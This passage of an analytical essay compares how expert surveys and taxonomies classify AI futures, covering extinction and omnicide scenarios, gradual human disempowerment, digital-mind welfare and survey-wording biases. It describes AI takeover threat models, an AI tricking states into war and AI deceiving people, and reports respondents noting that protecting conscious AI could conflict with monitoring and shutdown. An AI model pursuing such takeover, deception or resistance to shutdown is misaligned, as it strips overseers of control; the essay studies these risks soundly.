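A Delphi study from late 2025 appears much more pessimistic. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For this one, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, five risks remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration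 of power, and inequality and unemployment.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The actual chance is somewhere in between, and probably well above the estimate from LEAP's experts, who give a major harm event by 2031 at most a 25% chance, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count as one.

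Much of the gap may come from the word "event". LEAP's question covers single events, such as a blackout or an attack, but unemployment, environmental damage and cybercrime can each cost $100 billion gradually. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion even if no single crime were large. AI causes only part of these losses, but a Delphi expert could reasonably count the accumulated damage as a catastrophe, while a LEAP panellist could not count it as one event.

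LEAP also has a partial measure of AI-Dystopia: the number of the ten largest economies classed as authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that rates countries on democracy. There are currently two, China and Russia. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that there will be at least four. Panellists who expected more wrote that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. But the measure doesn't cover democracies in which a few owners take nearly all the income.

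### Health and wealth, but little more satisfaction

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel expected these deaths to fall by about a third by 2050 in the slow scenario and by 80% with rapid progress. Many panellists did not expect drugs discovered by AI to be the main reason in the near term, because they thought people kept dying of these diseases due to poverty and weak health systems. Some thought AI would help most by reducing poverty.

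The growth forecasts raise the same concern about who benefits. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in about fourteen years, compared with thirty-five at 2%. The forecast for emerging and developing economies is close to 6%, no more than they averaged in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that AI and robots would bring factories back to rich countries and stop poor countries from developing in the usual way, by moving workers from farms into manufacturing.

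Panellists expect almost no change in how people rate their own lives. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average in 2025 was 5.44. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between about 5.5 and 5.6, and none exceeds 6.1 for any group or speed of AI progress. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much. Some added that the new wealth would not be shared widely, or that people might lose their sense of purpose.

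The forecast for life satisfaction makes the rapid world hard to place on a spectrum, because its health and income resemble the start of Singularia while its inhabitants rate their lives about as people did in 2025. The ladder may be a poor measure, since people seem to rate their lives by comparison with those around them. A general improvement may therefore leave the average unchanged, so a panellist could expect lives to become much better and still forecast 5.6.

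### Where the experts disagree

The forecasts behind all these medians vary widely, and the conditional questions help show why. Two people can differ about 2050 because one expects capable AI sooner, or because they expect it to do different things. In March 2026, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues published a study of AI's economic effects, which found that experts disagree more about what capable AI will do than about how soon it will come.

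Disagreement about how much rapid AI progress would raise growth can affect forecasts more than disagreement about how likely it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI progress can only be slow or rapid, and that slow progress means growth of 2% in 2050. If two economists agree that rapid progress would bring 5% growth, but one gives it a 20% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 3.2%. If both instead give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 10%, their forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%, more than twice as far apart.

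The median expert on LEAP gives a one in ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by 10% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At that rate, an economy doubles about every seven years.

If Karger and colleagues are right, new evidence about the speed of AI progress will resolve less disagreement than people might hope. Economists can accept a benchmark result showing that a system does a month of professional work and still disagree about how many firms will use it, who will own it and what the displaced workers will do. LEAP's panellists have a similar dispute about catastrophe. Even when they assume the same rapid progress by 2030, they can disagree about whether governments would act on the first disasters in time to prevent a much larger one.

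## What do the classifications leave out or run together?

People who give the same probability to the worst outcome may have very different futures in mind. AI Impacts' direct question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts only deaths. The categories for good outcomes are at least as broad, and few schemes include a category for a future that is good for some people and bad for others.

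### Who does the killing

In Paperclipalypse, the worst of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, AI wipes out humanity in pursuit of its own goals. But humanity could also die out while AI did only what it was told. For example, rival states could program drone fleets to guard their borders and attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. One small violation could set off a counterattack that crosses another line, and leaders might keep fighting to avoid looking weak at home, until almost everyone was dead. The flowchart would classify this outcome as Paperclipalypse because civilisation had ended badly, even though the drones had followed orders.

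The drone war is one of the stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper defines an omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. It classifies omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. In the story about institutions, during an armed conflict between robotics companies and governments, one of the companies releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, and people starve.

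These five categories cover every possible omnicide, but some events fit more than one, such as a war between two states that an AI tricked into fighting. Critch and Tsimerman avoid double counting by placing each event in the earliest category that fits, with states before AI systems. Each category's probability therefore depends on the order. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to an omnicide that a state intends and 3% to one that an AI intends, with both figures including the same 1% for events that fit both. States then get 3% and AI systems get 2%. Putting AI systems first would swap these figures. The total is 5% either way, but the order affects how much of the danger appears to come from AI systems.

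Critch and Tsimerman call an omnicide intentional even if somebody meant to kill only some people and the violence spread. An escalating border clash therefore falls in the same category as a plan to exterminate humanity, although a hotline between governments, which might stop the clash, would do nothing about the plan.

The classifications leave out gradual extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. If people came to prefer AI companions and had too few children, humanity could die out without anyone being killed, perhaps after several contented generations. A scheme based on survival would put that future in the same class as extinction in a drone war. Someone who cares mainly about suffering might put it much nearer the beneficial end.

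### Sudden and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes catastrophes by how they come about. In a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For instance, disinformation might destroy trust in elections while cyberattacks make payment systems unreliable and automation puts millions out of work. A bank failure that a healthy society would survive could then trigger the collapse.

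Researchers usually treat disinformation and job losses as social risks rather than existential ones, because the damage is smaller and societies can recover. Kasirzadeh objects that social harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. If she is right, forecasts that consider one harm at a time will miss part of the danger. The Delphi study of 272 experts, for instance, asked about 24 risks separately.

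It is also hard to say whether AI is responsible for an accumulative catastrophe. If a drought destroys a society that AI had been weakening for twenty years, some investigators will blame AI and others the drought. And if the final shock has not come by 2050, forecasters might still classify the weakened society as Futurama.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk on several dimensions rather than with a single label. These include whether anyone intends the harm and how many agents take part. Gradual loss of control, for example, is unintentional, involves many agents and is non-linear, meaning small steps can have disproportionate effects.

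### Losing influence while getting richer

People could also lose control of their civilisation without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Governments that depend on taxes from workers have a reason to keep them productive and give them a say.

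If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments no longer depend on human workers. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. People and firms expect AI to take over more work, so they invest less in training, which makes humans even less competitive. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so voters may find it hard to reverse the trend.

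Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy is rich. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 100% to 10%. People's income doubles, but AI systems direct nine-tenths of spending. If those systems bid up the price of food and energy fivefold, people's doubled income buys only 40% as much food and energy as before.

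Judged by average income and life expectancy, relative disempowerment would look like Futurama. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people can no longer direct resources towards what they want. It may also not happen in any single year. A forecaster in 2050 could find elections, parliaments and human company directors but be unable to tell whether any of them still matter.

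Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios like these are unlikely to unfold as described. In his view, the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or power might strike, riot, elect new governments or ban the technology. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists.

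The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that resistance would be difficult, but Jedlička's historical cases give reason to doubt that it would always fail. That makes permanent disempowerment less certain but does not make a good outcome much more likely, since the conflict could also be disastrous. If a country went to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and the war permanently ended AI research, the outcome would result from the prospect of AI that was never built.

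### Survival, capacity and influence

Extinction, collapse and loss of control differ in what remains afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes describing each future on three dimensions: whether humans survive, whether civilisation has enough capacity for a viable human future, and whether people have meaningful influence over its direction. A loss counts as existential only if it is permanent. The table applies these criteria to five imagined futures.

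| Do humans survive? | Can they keep or restore civilisation? | Can they keep or regain influence? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A terrible war, after which societies rebuild |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rich societies in which AI makes every important decision for good |
| Yes | No | Yes | Self-governing villages that can never rebuild industry |
| Yes | No | No | Scattered survivors in a world that machines control |
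| No | No | No | Extinction |

If machines can count as humanity's successors, as they do in Tegmark's Descendants scenario, human extinction may not always mean losing the other two. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as the end of humanity's prospects, but note that anyone who accepts successors would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

The three losses can also overlap, so adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one occurring. A forecaster might give 3% to extinction, 2% to irreversible collapse among survivors and 10% to permanent disempowerment of survivors. The combined chance is 15% if collapse and disempowerment never occur together, but 13% if every collapse also permanently disempowers the survivors.

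Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that do not. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and, if it happens, an 80% chance that humanity recovers without any permanent loss. The existential risk from catastrophe is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.80), or 2%. If there is also a 6% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total existential risk is 8%. A survey question about mass deaths alone would miss three-quarters of that total. It would also include catastrophes from which humanity recovers, which have a separate 8% chance (10% − 2%).

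These distinctions are useful but hard to apply. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no agreed measure of influence, and say that people can have it without supervising every machine. Permanence is even harder to judge, because a society that has not recovered by 2050 might recover in 2090. To call the loss permanent, a forecaster needs evidence of why recovery is impossible, which a description of the world in 2050 may not provide.

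### How good is a good future?

A world could avoid all three losses and still achieve little of what was possible. In *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay for Forethought, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) separates *Surviving* from *Flourishing*. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing is the value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill thinks Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing is below 10%.

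If Surviving (S) is exactly 80% and Flourishing (F) is exactly 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the second gain is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)] times the first, which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F.

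MacAskill acknowledges in his forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument for prioritizing flourishing fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If Surviving is 5% and Flourishing is 10%, for example, preventing catastrophe would gain twice as much as achieving flourishing.

Most classifications cannot show how good forecasters expect non-catastrophic outcomes to be. Two forecasters might both give an 80% chance to what Bostrom calls an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If one expects such outcomes to achieve 10% of the possible value and the other expects 60%, their overall expected values are 8% and 48%, counting catastrophe as zero.

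Forethought expects a low figure. It suggests treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that a serious flaw in any one ruins the total. If five factors each reach 80% of their best level, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The inhabitants might not notice the flaws. They could ban the most valuable goods because these seem unnatural, or fill the universe with blissful beings that have no knowledge or friendships. But if only conscious experience matters, the mistake would be to use resources for knowledge and friendship instead of more bliss.

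MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that people may be unable to do much about Flourishing. He therefore claims only that it deserves roughly as much priority as Surviving. Preventing a moral mistake in the distant future requires knowing what the mistake would be, so the task is less clear than preventing a pandemic.

A great future could also be likely even if very few possible futures are great. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet flight is common because engineers aimed for it. MacAskill doubts that future people will aim for a great future as effectively, partly because they may never agree on what one is.

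One reader of the forum post argued that survival could be bad if the future contains vast numbers of suffering digital minds, which would make improving the future a safer aim than prolonging it. Another replied that attempts to improve the future can easily backfire. For example, giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but would disempower humans if the digital beings greatly outnumbered them. MacAskill agreed with the first reader but accepted that any particular attempt to improve the future might be unreliable.

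In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader compared society to a ship and accepted that the best futures are a tiny island. The reader argued that, since the ship will probably miss the island, it would be better to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters. This seems a strong objection to aiming at a particular ideal, which MacAskill also opposes. He wants a society that can find its own way to a near-best future, so he and the reader may disagree mostly about which improvements come first.

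Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the Forethought essays with MacAskill, conceded in the thread that the series does not discuss futures worse than nothing. He also warned that a small percentage can mislead. A future with 0.001% of the best feasible value would be almost indistinguishable from extinction on a chart of attainable value, but it might still be far better than the present, and its joys would be real.

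### Good for whom, and for how long?

On AI Impacts' five-step scale, a future could count as "more or less neutral" because AI changes almost nothing, or because it makes half of humanity much happier and the other half equally miserable. These futures would be very different to live in, and they call for different policies.

Outcomes could differ between countries. Jedlička argues that AI may spread at different speeds and that political regimes may use it differently. One government might share the profits from AI among its citizens, while another uses AI to watch and punish its own. The first country would fit Futurama and the second AI-Dystopia, but a forecaster has to choose one answer for the whole world. Several of LEAP's panellists expect rapid AI progress to benefit rich countries more than poor ones.

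The divide between winners and losers could also run within a country. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares who wins and loses in three well-known visions of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, expects everyone to lose if superintelligence has the wrong goals. The investor Marc Andreessen sees entrepreneurs and engineers as the source of progress and expects markets to spread the benefits. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities and wants those communities to be free to refuse harmful systems.

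DAIR's concerns are especially hard to place on an ordered list of futures. Critics who share its outlook point to biased decisions, surveillance and exploited workers. These harms exist now and could continue in a world that most people would call good. The Futurama scenario allows for careless and malicious use of AI, so a forecaster can choose it without saying whether the same groups would still be harmed.

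Judging every future by its state on 1 January 2050 gives each world one class, but it ignores what happened before and what will happen next. Suppose AI-assisted wars kill a third of humanity in the 2030s, and the survivors build a fair and prosperous society by 2050. In a second world, decades of peace and plenty end in 2049, when a dictator takes power. A forecaster who looks only at 2050 would rate the first world above the second.

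Two worlds can also look the same in 2050 but be heading in different directions. MacAskill coined the word *viatopia* for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many options still open and careful ways of making major decisions. Such a society might be no richer or happier in 2050 than one about to lose control of its AI systems. Its advantage is the better futures it could still reach, which the descriptions of the five worlds leave out.

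### Minds that nobody counted

Most spectra classify futures by how AI affects humans. Kasirzadeh also writes about risks to "humanity" because most of the debate does, but adds that this choice does not mean other sentient beings matter less. If AI systems become conscious, leaving them out could put a future in the wrong class.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad told them to consider only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, to avoid arguments about huge numbers of very simple minds.

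In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents were also asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. Their median forecast was then that digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

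A digital mind with the capacity for welfare could be happy or miserable. Respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Some thought designers would build systems to enjoy their existence, while others feared neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. Most respondents expected the public to underestimate how much welfare these minds are capable of, so people might not notice if most of them were miserable.

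Suppose a Futurama in 2050 contains eight billion people whose lives are worth +1 each on some scale of welfare. It also contains digital minds with the capacity of four billion people, whose lives are worth −3 per human-sized unit. The total is 8 − 12 = −4 billion, so a world that is good for every human is bad overall. If the digital minds' lives were worth +3 per unit, the total would be +20 billion. A forecaster who looked only at the humans could not tell which of these was true.

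Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. That agreement suggests the date doesn't just reflect specialists' enthusiasm, but it is weak evidence because nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness.

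Helping digital minds could conflict with keeping people in charge. Caviola and Saad's respondents noted that monitoring AI systems and shutting them down might harm those that are conscious, and that protecting the systems could make them harder to control. Some respondents also saw overlap between the two aims, since AI that shares its developers' goals needs less coercion.

Animals, which certainly exist, raise the same question. Forethought estimates that tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, perhaps suffering enough to outweigh most or all of humanity's gains in wellbeing. A prosperous 2050 with twice as many factory farms could therefore be better for people but worse overall. Human extinction might also leave most wild animals alive, which matters greatly to anyone who thinks their lives are mostly good or mostly bad. MacAskill expects wild animals to matter little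 in the long run because digital beings could use the sun's whole output, about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth. That argument depends on civilisation spreading through the solar system, and is no reason to ignore animals in 2050.

### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

A forecaster could include all these differences by rating each future on several scales, but would then have to combine the ratings to rank the futures. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much combining ratings can hide.

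The experts rated severity on a single scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The organisers had defined each level beforehand across ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to rights. Level 5 grouped a worldwide collapse of democracy with the thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. The organisers admit that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

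The levels also imply a dollar value for a life, which falls as the harm grows. "Substantial" harm ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" harm begins above a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The organisers probably did not intend this. They needed a rubric for very different harms and adapted the best ones they could find.

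None of the ten areas directly covered harm to animals or AI systems. The organisers asked experts to rate the risk to AI welfare by adapting the column on human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings mostly reflected confusion about the question.

Risks with the same average severity can also differ in their chance of causing the worst outcome. Experts gave "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and "competitive dynamics", meaning a race to deploy AI, the same mean severity of 3.49. But they put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this gap may not be real.

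Better data would help researchers estimate how many people a pandemic would kill or how much a blackout would cost, but it would not establish how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship. Surveys could show what people value, but somebody would still have to decide whether to count future generations, animals or digital minds, and what to do when the answers conflict. Even if they agreed on every forecast, Andreessen would presumably give more weight to growth and DAIR more to equality.

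The ranking of futures depends on how the scales are combined as well as how they are weighted. Suppose health and freedom are each scored from 0 to 1. One future scores 0.9 for health and 0.1 for freedom, and another scores 0.5 for both. If the scores are added with equal weights, both futures total 1.0. If they are multiplied, as Forethought suggests for the value of the future, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.25. Adding lets good health make up for a lack of freedom, while multiplying largely prevents this, so choosing between the methods requires a moral judgment.

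Keeping the scales separate also has a drawback, because many futures then can't be ranked. Without weights, one future is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. If scores on ten scales were independent and never tied, two randomly chosen futures would have only a 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ chance of being comparable, or one in 512. With three scales, the chance would be one in four. Real scores are not independent, since wars damage both health and wealth, so more pairs would be comparable. But the comparison would still not settle many of the choices that governments face, such as whether to accept slower growth in exchange for tighter control of AI.

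Separate scales also make forecasting harder. Ten scales with five levels each allow nearly ten million combinations, too many for anyone to give each a sensible probability. Forecasting each scale separately is easier, but it doesn't show how likely the harms are to occur together. If someone gives mass deaths and worldwide dictatorship a 10% chance each, the chance of avoiding both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

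A government that declines to set explicit weights still sets them implicitly through its actions. If it spends a billion dollars on preventing pandemics and a million on protecting elections, it has made a judgement about what matters and what it can change. If the weights are published, critics can at least replace them and see whether the ranking changes.

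## How do the categories and their wording change the probabilities?

Psychologists have found that details such as whether a survey form offers two answers or ten change the probabilities people give, including experts, though such details should not affect what a person believes about extinction. Similar effects appear in surveys about AI, including one in which two ways of asking for a probability produced answers that differed by a factor of 750,000.

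### The pull of equal shares

If a form lists five outcomes and a respondent has no idea which is most likely, the obvious answer is 20% for each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from equal shares even when they have some idea which outcomes are more likely, and then adjust too little. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the form divides the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call *partition dependence*.

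Their first two studies found the effect for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. Two more found that it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. The fifth found it even among top experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes asking people for probabilities. Nobody knows much about 2050, so the effect is probably stronger in forecasts for that year than in forecasts for next month.

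A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models a stated probability as a weighted sum of the support a person sees for the event and a prior belief that all the listed categories are equally likely. Suppose someone believes that extinction has a 5% chance, and their answer gives 70% weight to this belief and 30% to the equal share. With these weights, which are invented for illustration, the person would write down 18.5% if the list had two categories and 6.5% if it had ten.

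| Classes on the form | Equal share | Calculation | Stated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 | 6.5% |

The same person seems almost three times as worried on the shortest form as on the longest. All three answers are above 5% because the pull raises probabilities below the equal share and lowers those above it. Someone who believes Futurama has a 60% chance would write 48% on a list of five, so the answers are more evenly spread than the person's beliefs. Futurama led the Metaculus question on the five worlds with just under 30%, not far above an equal share of 20%. Some of that evenness could come from the list, although the forecasters may just be unsure or disagree with one another.

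The designer of a spectrum also decides how many of its classes are bad. Humanity disappears in one of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds and in three of Tegmark's twelve futures. Assigning equal probability to every outcome on a list would therefore give humanity a 20% chance of disappearing on the first list and 25% on the second, without using any evidence about AI.

### Naming the parts of a class

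Suppose a form lists the five kinds of omnicide from Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, with "no omnicide" as the sixth answer. An equal split across the six answers would give omnicide five-sixths of the probability. With the weights from the table, a person who believes the chance of omnicide is 5% would give the five kinds a total of 28.5%.

The total could also rise because seeing an escalating drone war on the form may remind people of a danger they had overlooked, or make them take it more seriously. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Naming the parts of a possibility, which they call unpacking, raises the probability people give it, and naming the parts of the alternative lowers it.

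Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested whether listing more categories changes the probabilities people give. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list, which added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The total probability of everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have been the same on both lists, but doctors put it at 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

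Partition dependence could explain part of this result. The short list had three answers, one of which was "none of the above." The long list had six, and four of them covered the same possibilities as that one answer. Fox and Clemen argue that overlooked possibilities, vague categories and guesses about what the researcher wants cannot fully explain such shifts. An AI survey that named more kinds of catastrophe could produce both effects.

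In a second experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

- The man dies in hospital: 14% on average.
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%.
- He lives for between one and ten years: 55%.
- He lives for more than ten years: 69%.

Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the answers should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. All four groups also gave higher figures than the frequencies in the medical literature. In this case, focusing on one outcome made the answers less accurate. If separate groups of forecasters each judged one of the five AI worlds, their answers might well add up to more than 100% too, but there is no literature on past AI transitions to show which answers were too high.

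The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, those asked for the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay gave 78% on average, and those asked for his chance of dying during it gave 21%. This suggests that a question with a clear opposite, such as whether humanity will still exist in 2100, avoids one source of inflation. But two opposite judgements do not always total 100%, as Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. In one earlier study, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the reverse. The two averages totalled less than 100%, perhaps because people who know little about either liquid hesitate to back either claim.

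Unpacking a category into specific possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% wanted a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. A government report that lists six ways AI could kill people but describes the good outcome only as "benefits for society" might similarly influence ministers, even if they already knew about all six.

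### Detail that makes a story believable

A story differs from an unpacked category because everything in the story has to happen, while any one of the category's alternatives would be enough. Two things happening together can never be more probable than either one alone, yet people often judge the combination to be more probable, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85%, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

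Some participants may have taken "probable" to mean "believable", and a more detailed description can be more believable. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another group which statement they would rather bet $10 on, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. When 64 graduate students with training in statistics rated the two statements, 36% wrongly rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. So the ambiguity of the word may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

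Another experiment is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average answer of 0.14%. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would suspend relations, and gave 0.47%. (Both figures are geometric means, which a few very large answers distort less than they distort ordinary averages.) The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though it required an invasion as well.

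The invasion seems to have supplied a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability then raises their estimate of both happening. Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In one problem, students ranked the likelihood of statements about a man under police investigation. Among those who read only that he killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. Among those who read that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

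In *AI 2027*, the theft of a model and the race with China similarly serve as reasons for the fatal decision. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that using scenarios as the main way to judge probabilities can be highly misleading. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the finding to futurists and asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

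Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who finds every step convincing may feel far more than 35% confident about the ending.

### Splitting a claim into too many steps

A scenario with many steps can still be likely, because the steps are often correlated. Whatever makes one step happen also makes the next more likely. If the first of ten steps has a 90% chance and each of the other nine has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98⁹, or about 75%.

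The other reply is that many different storylines can lead to the same outcome. A world could lose control of its AI without any theft, or with a different country in the lead. If twelve mutually exclusive storylines each have a 3% chance, together they give the outcome a 36% chance. Showing that one storyline is improbable is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is improbable.

Yudkowsky has also warned about the opposite mistake, in which people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy can make almost anything look improbable by breaking one path to it into a long series of requirements. Even events that have already happened can be made to look improbable this way. For example, any living person's birth required each pair of their ancestors to meet, and multiplying those chances gives a number close to zero.

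Dividing a claim into more steps can greatly change its estimated probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, but if a critic splits each step into three and gives every part 90%, the result is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The critic should have raised each part to about 96.5% to keep the total at 35%, but people seldom assign such numbers to claims about the future.

Partition dependence could make this worse by pulling the estimate for each step toward 50%, the equal share for a question with two answers. With the invented weights from before, someone who believes a step is 98% certain would write 83.6%. Multiplying ten steps at 98% gives about 82%, while ten at 83.6% gives about 17%, so the person could reject a conclusion that their own beliefs strongly support.

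Telling a story about how a catastrophe happens tends to make it seem too likely, while dividing it into stages tends to make it seem too unlikely, so each side in an argument about AI has a method that favors its view. A fairer check is to estimate the probability of the final outcome directly, estimate it again step by step, and look for the step that accounts for the difference.

### Small changes in the AI Impacts surveys

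AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of some questions, which makes its surveys useful for studying wording. In 2023 there were three versions of its direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| Cause of the catastrophe in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
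| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

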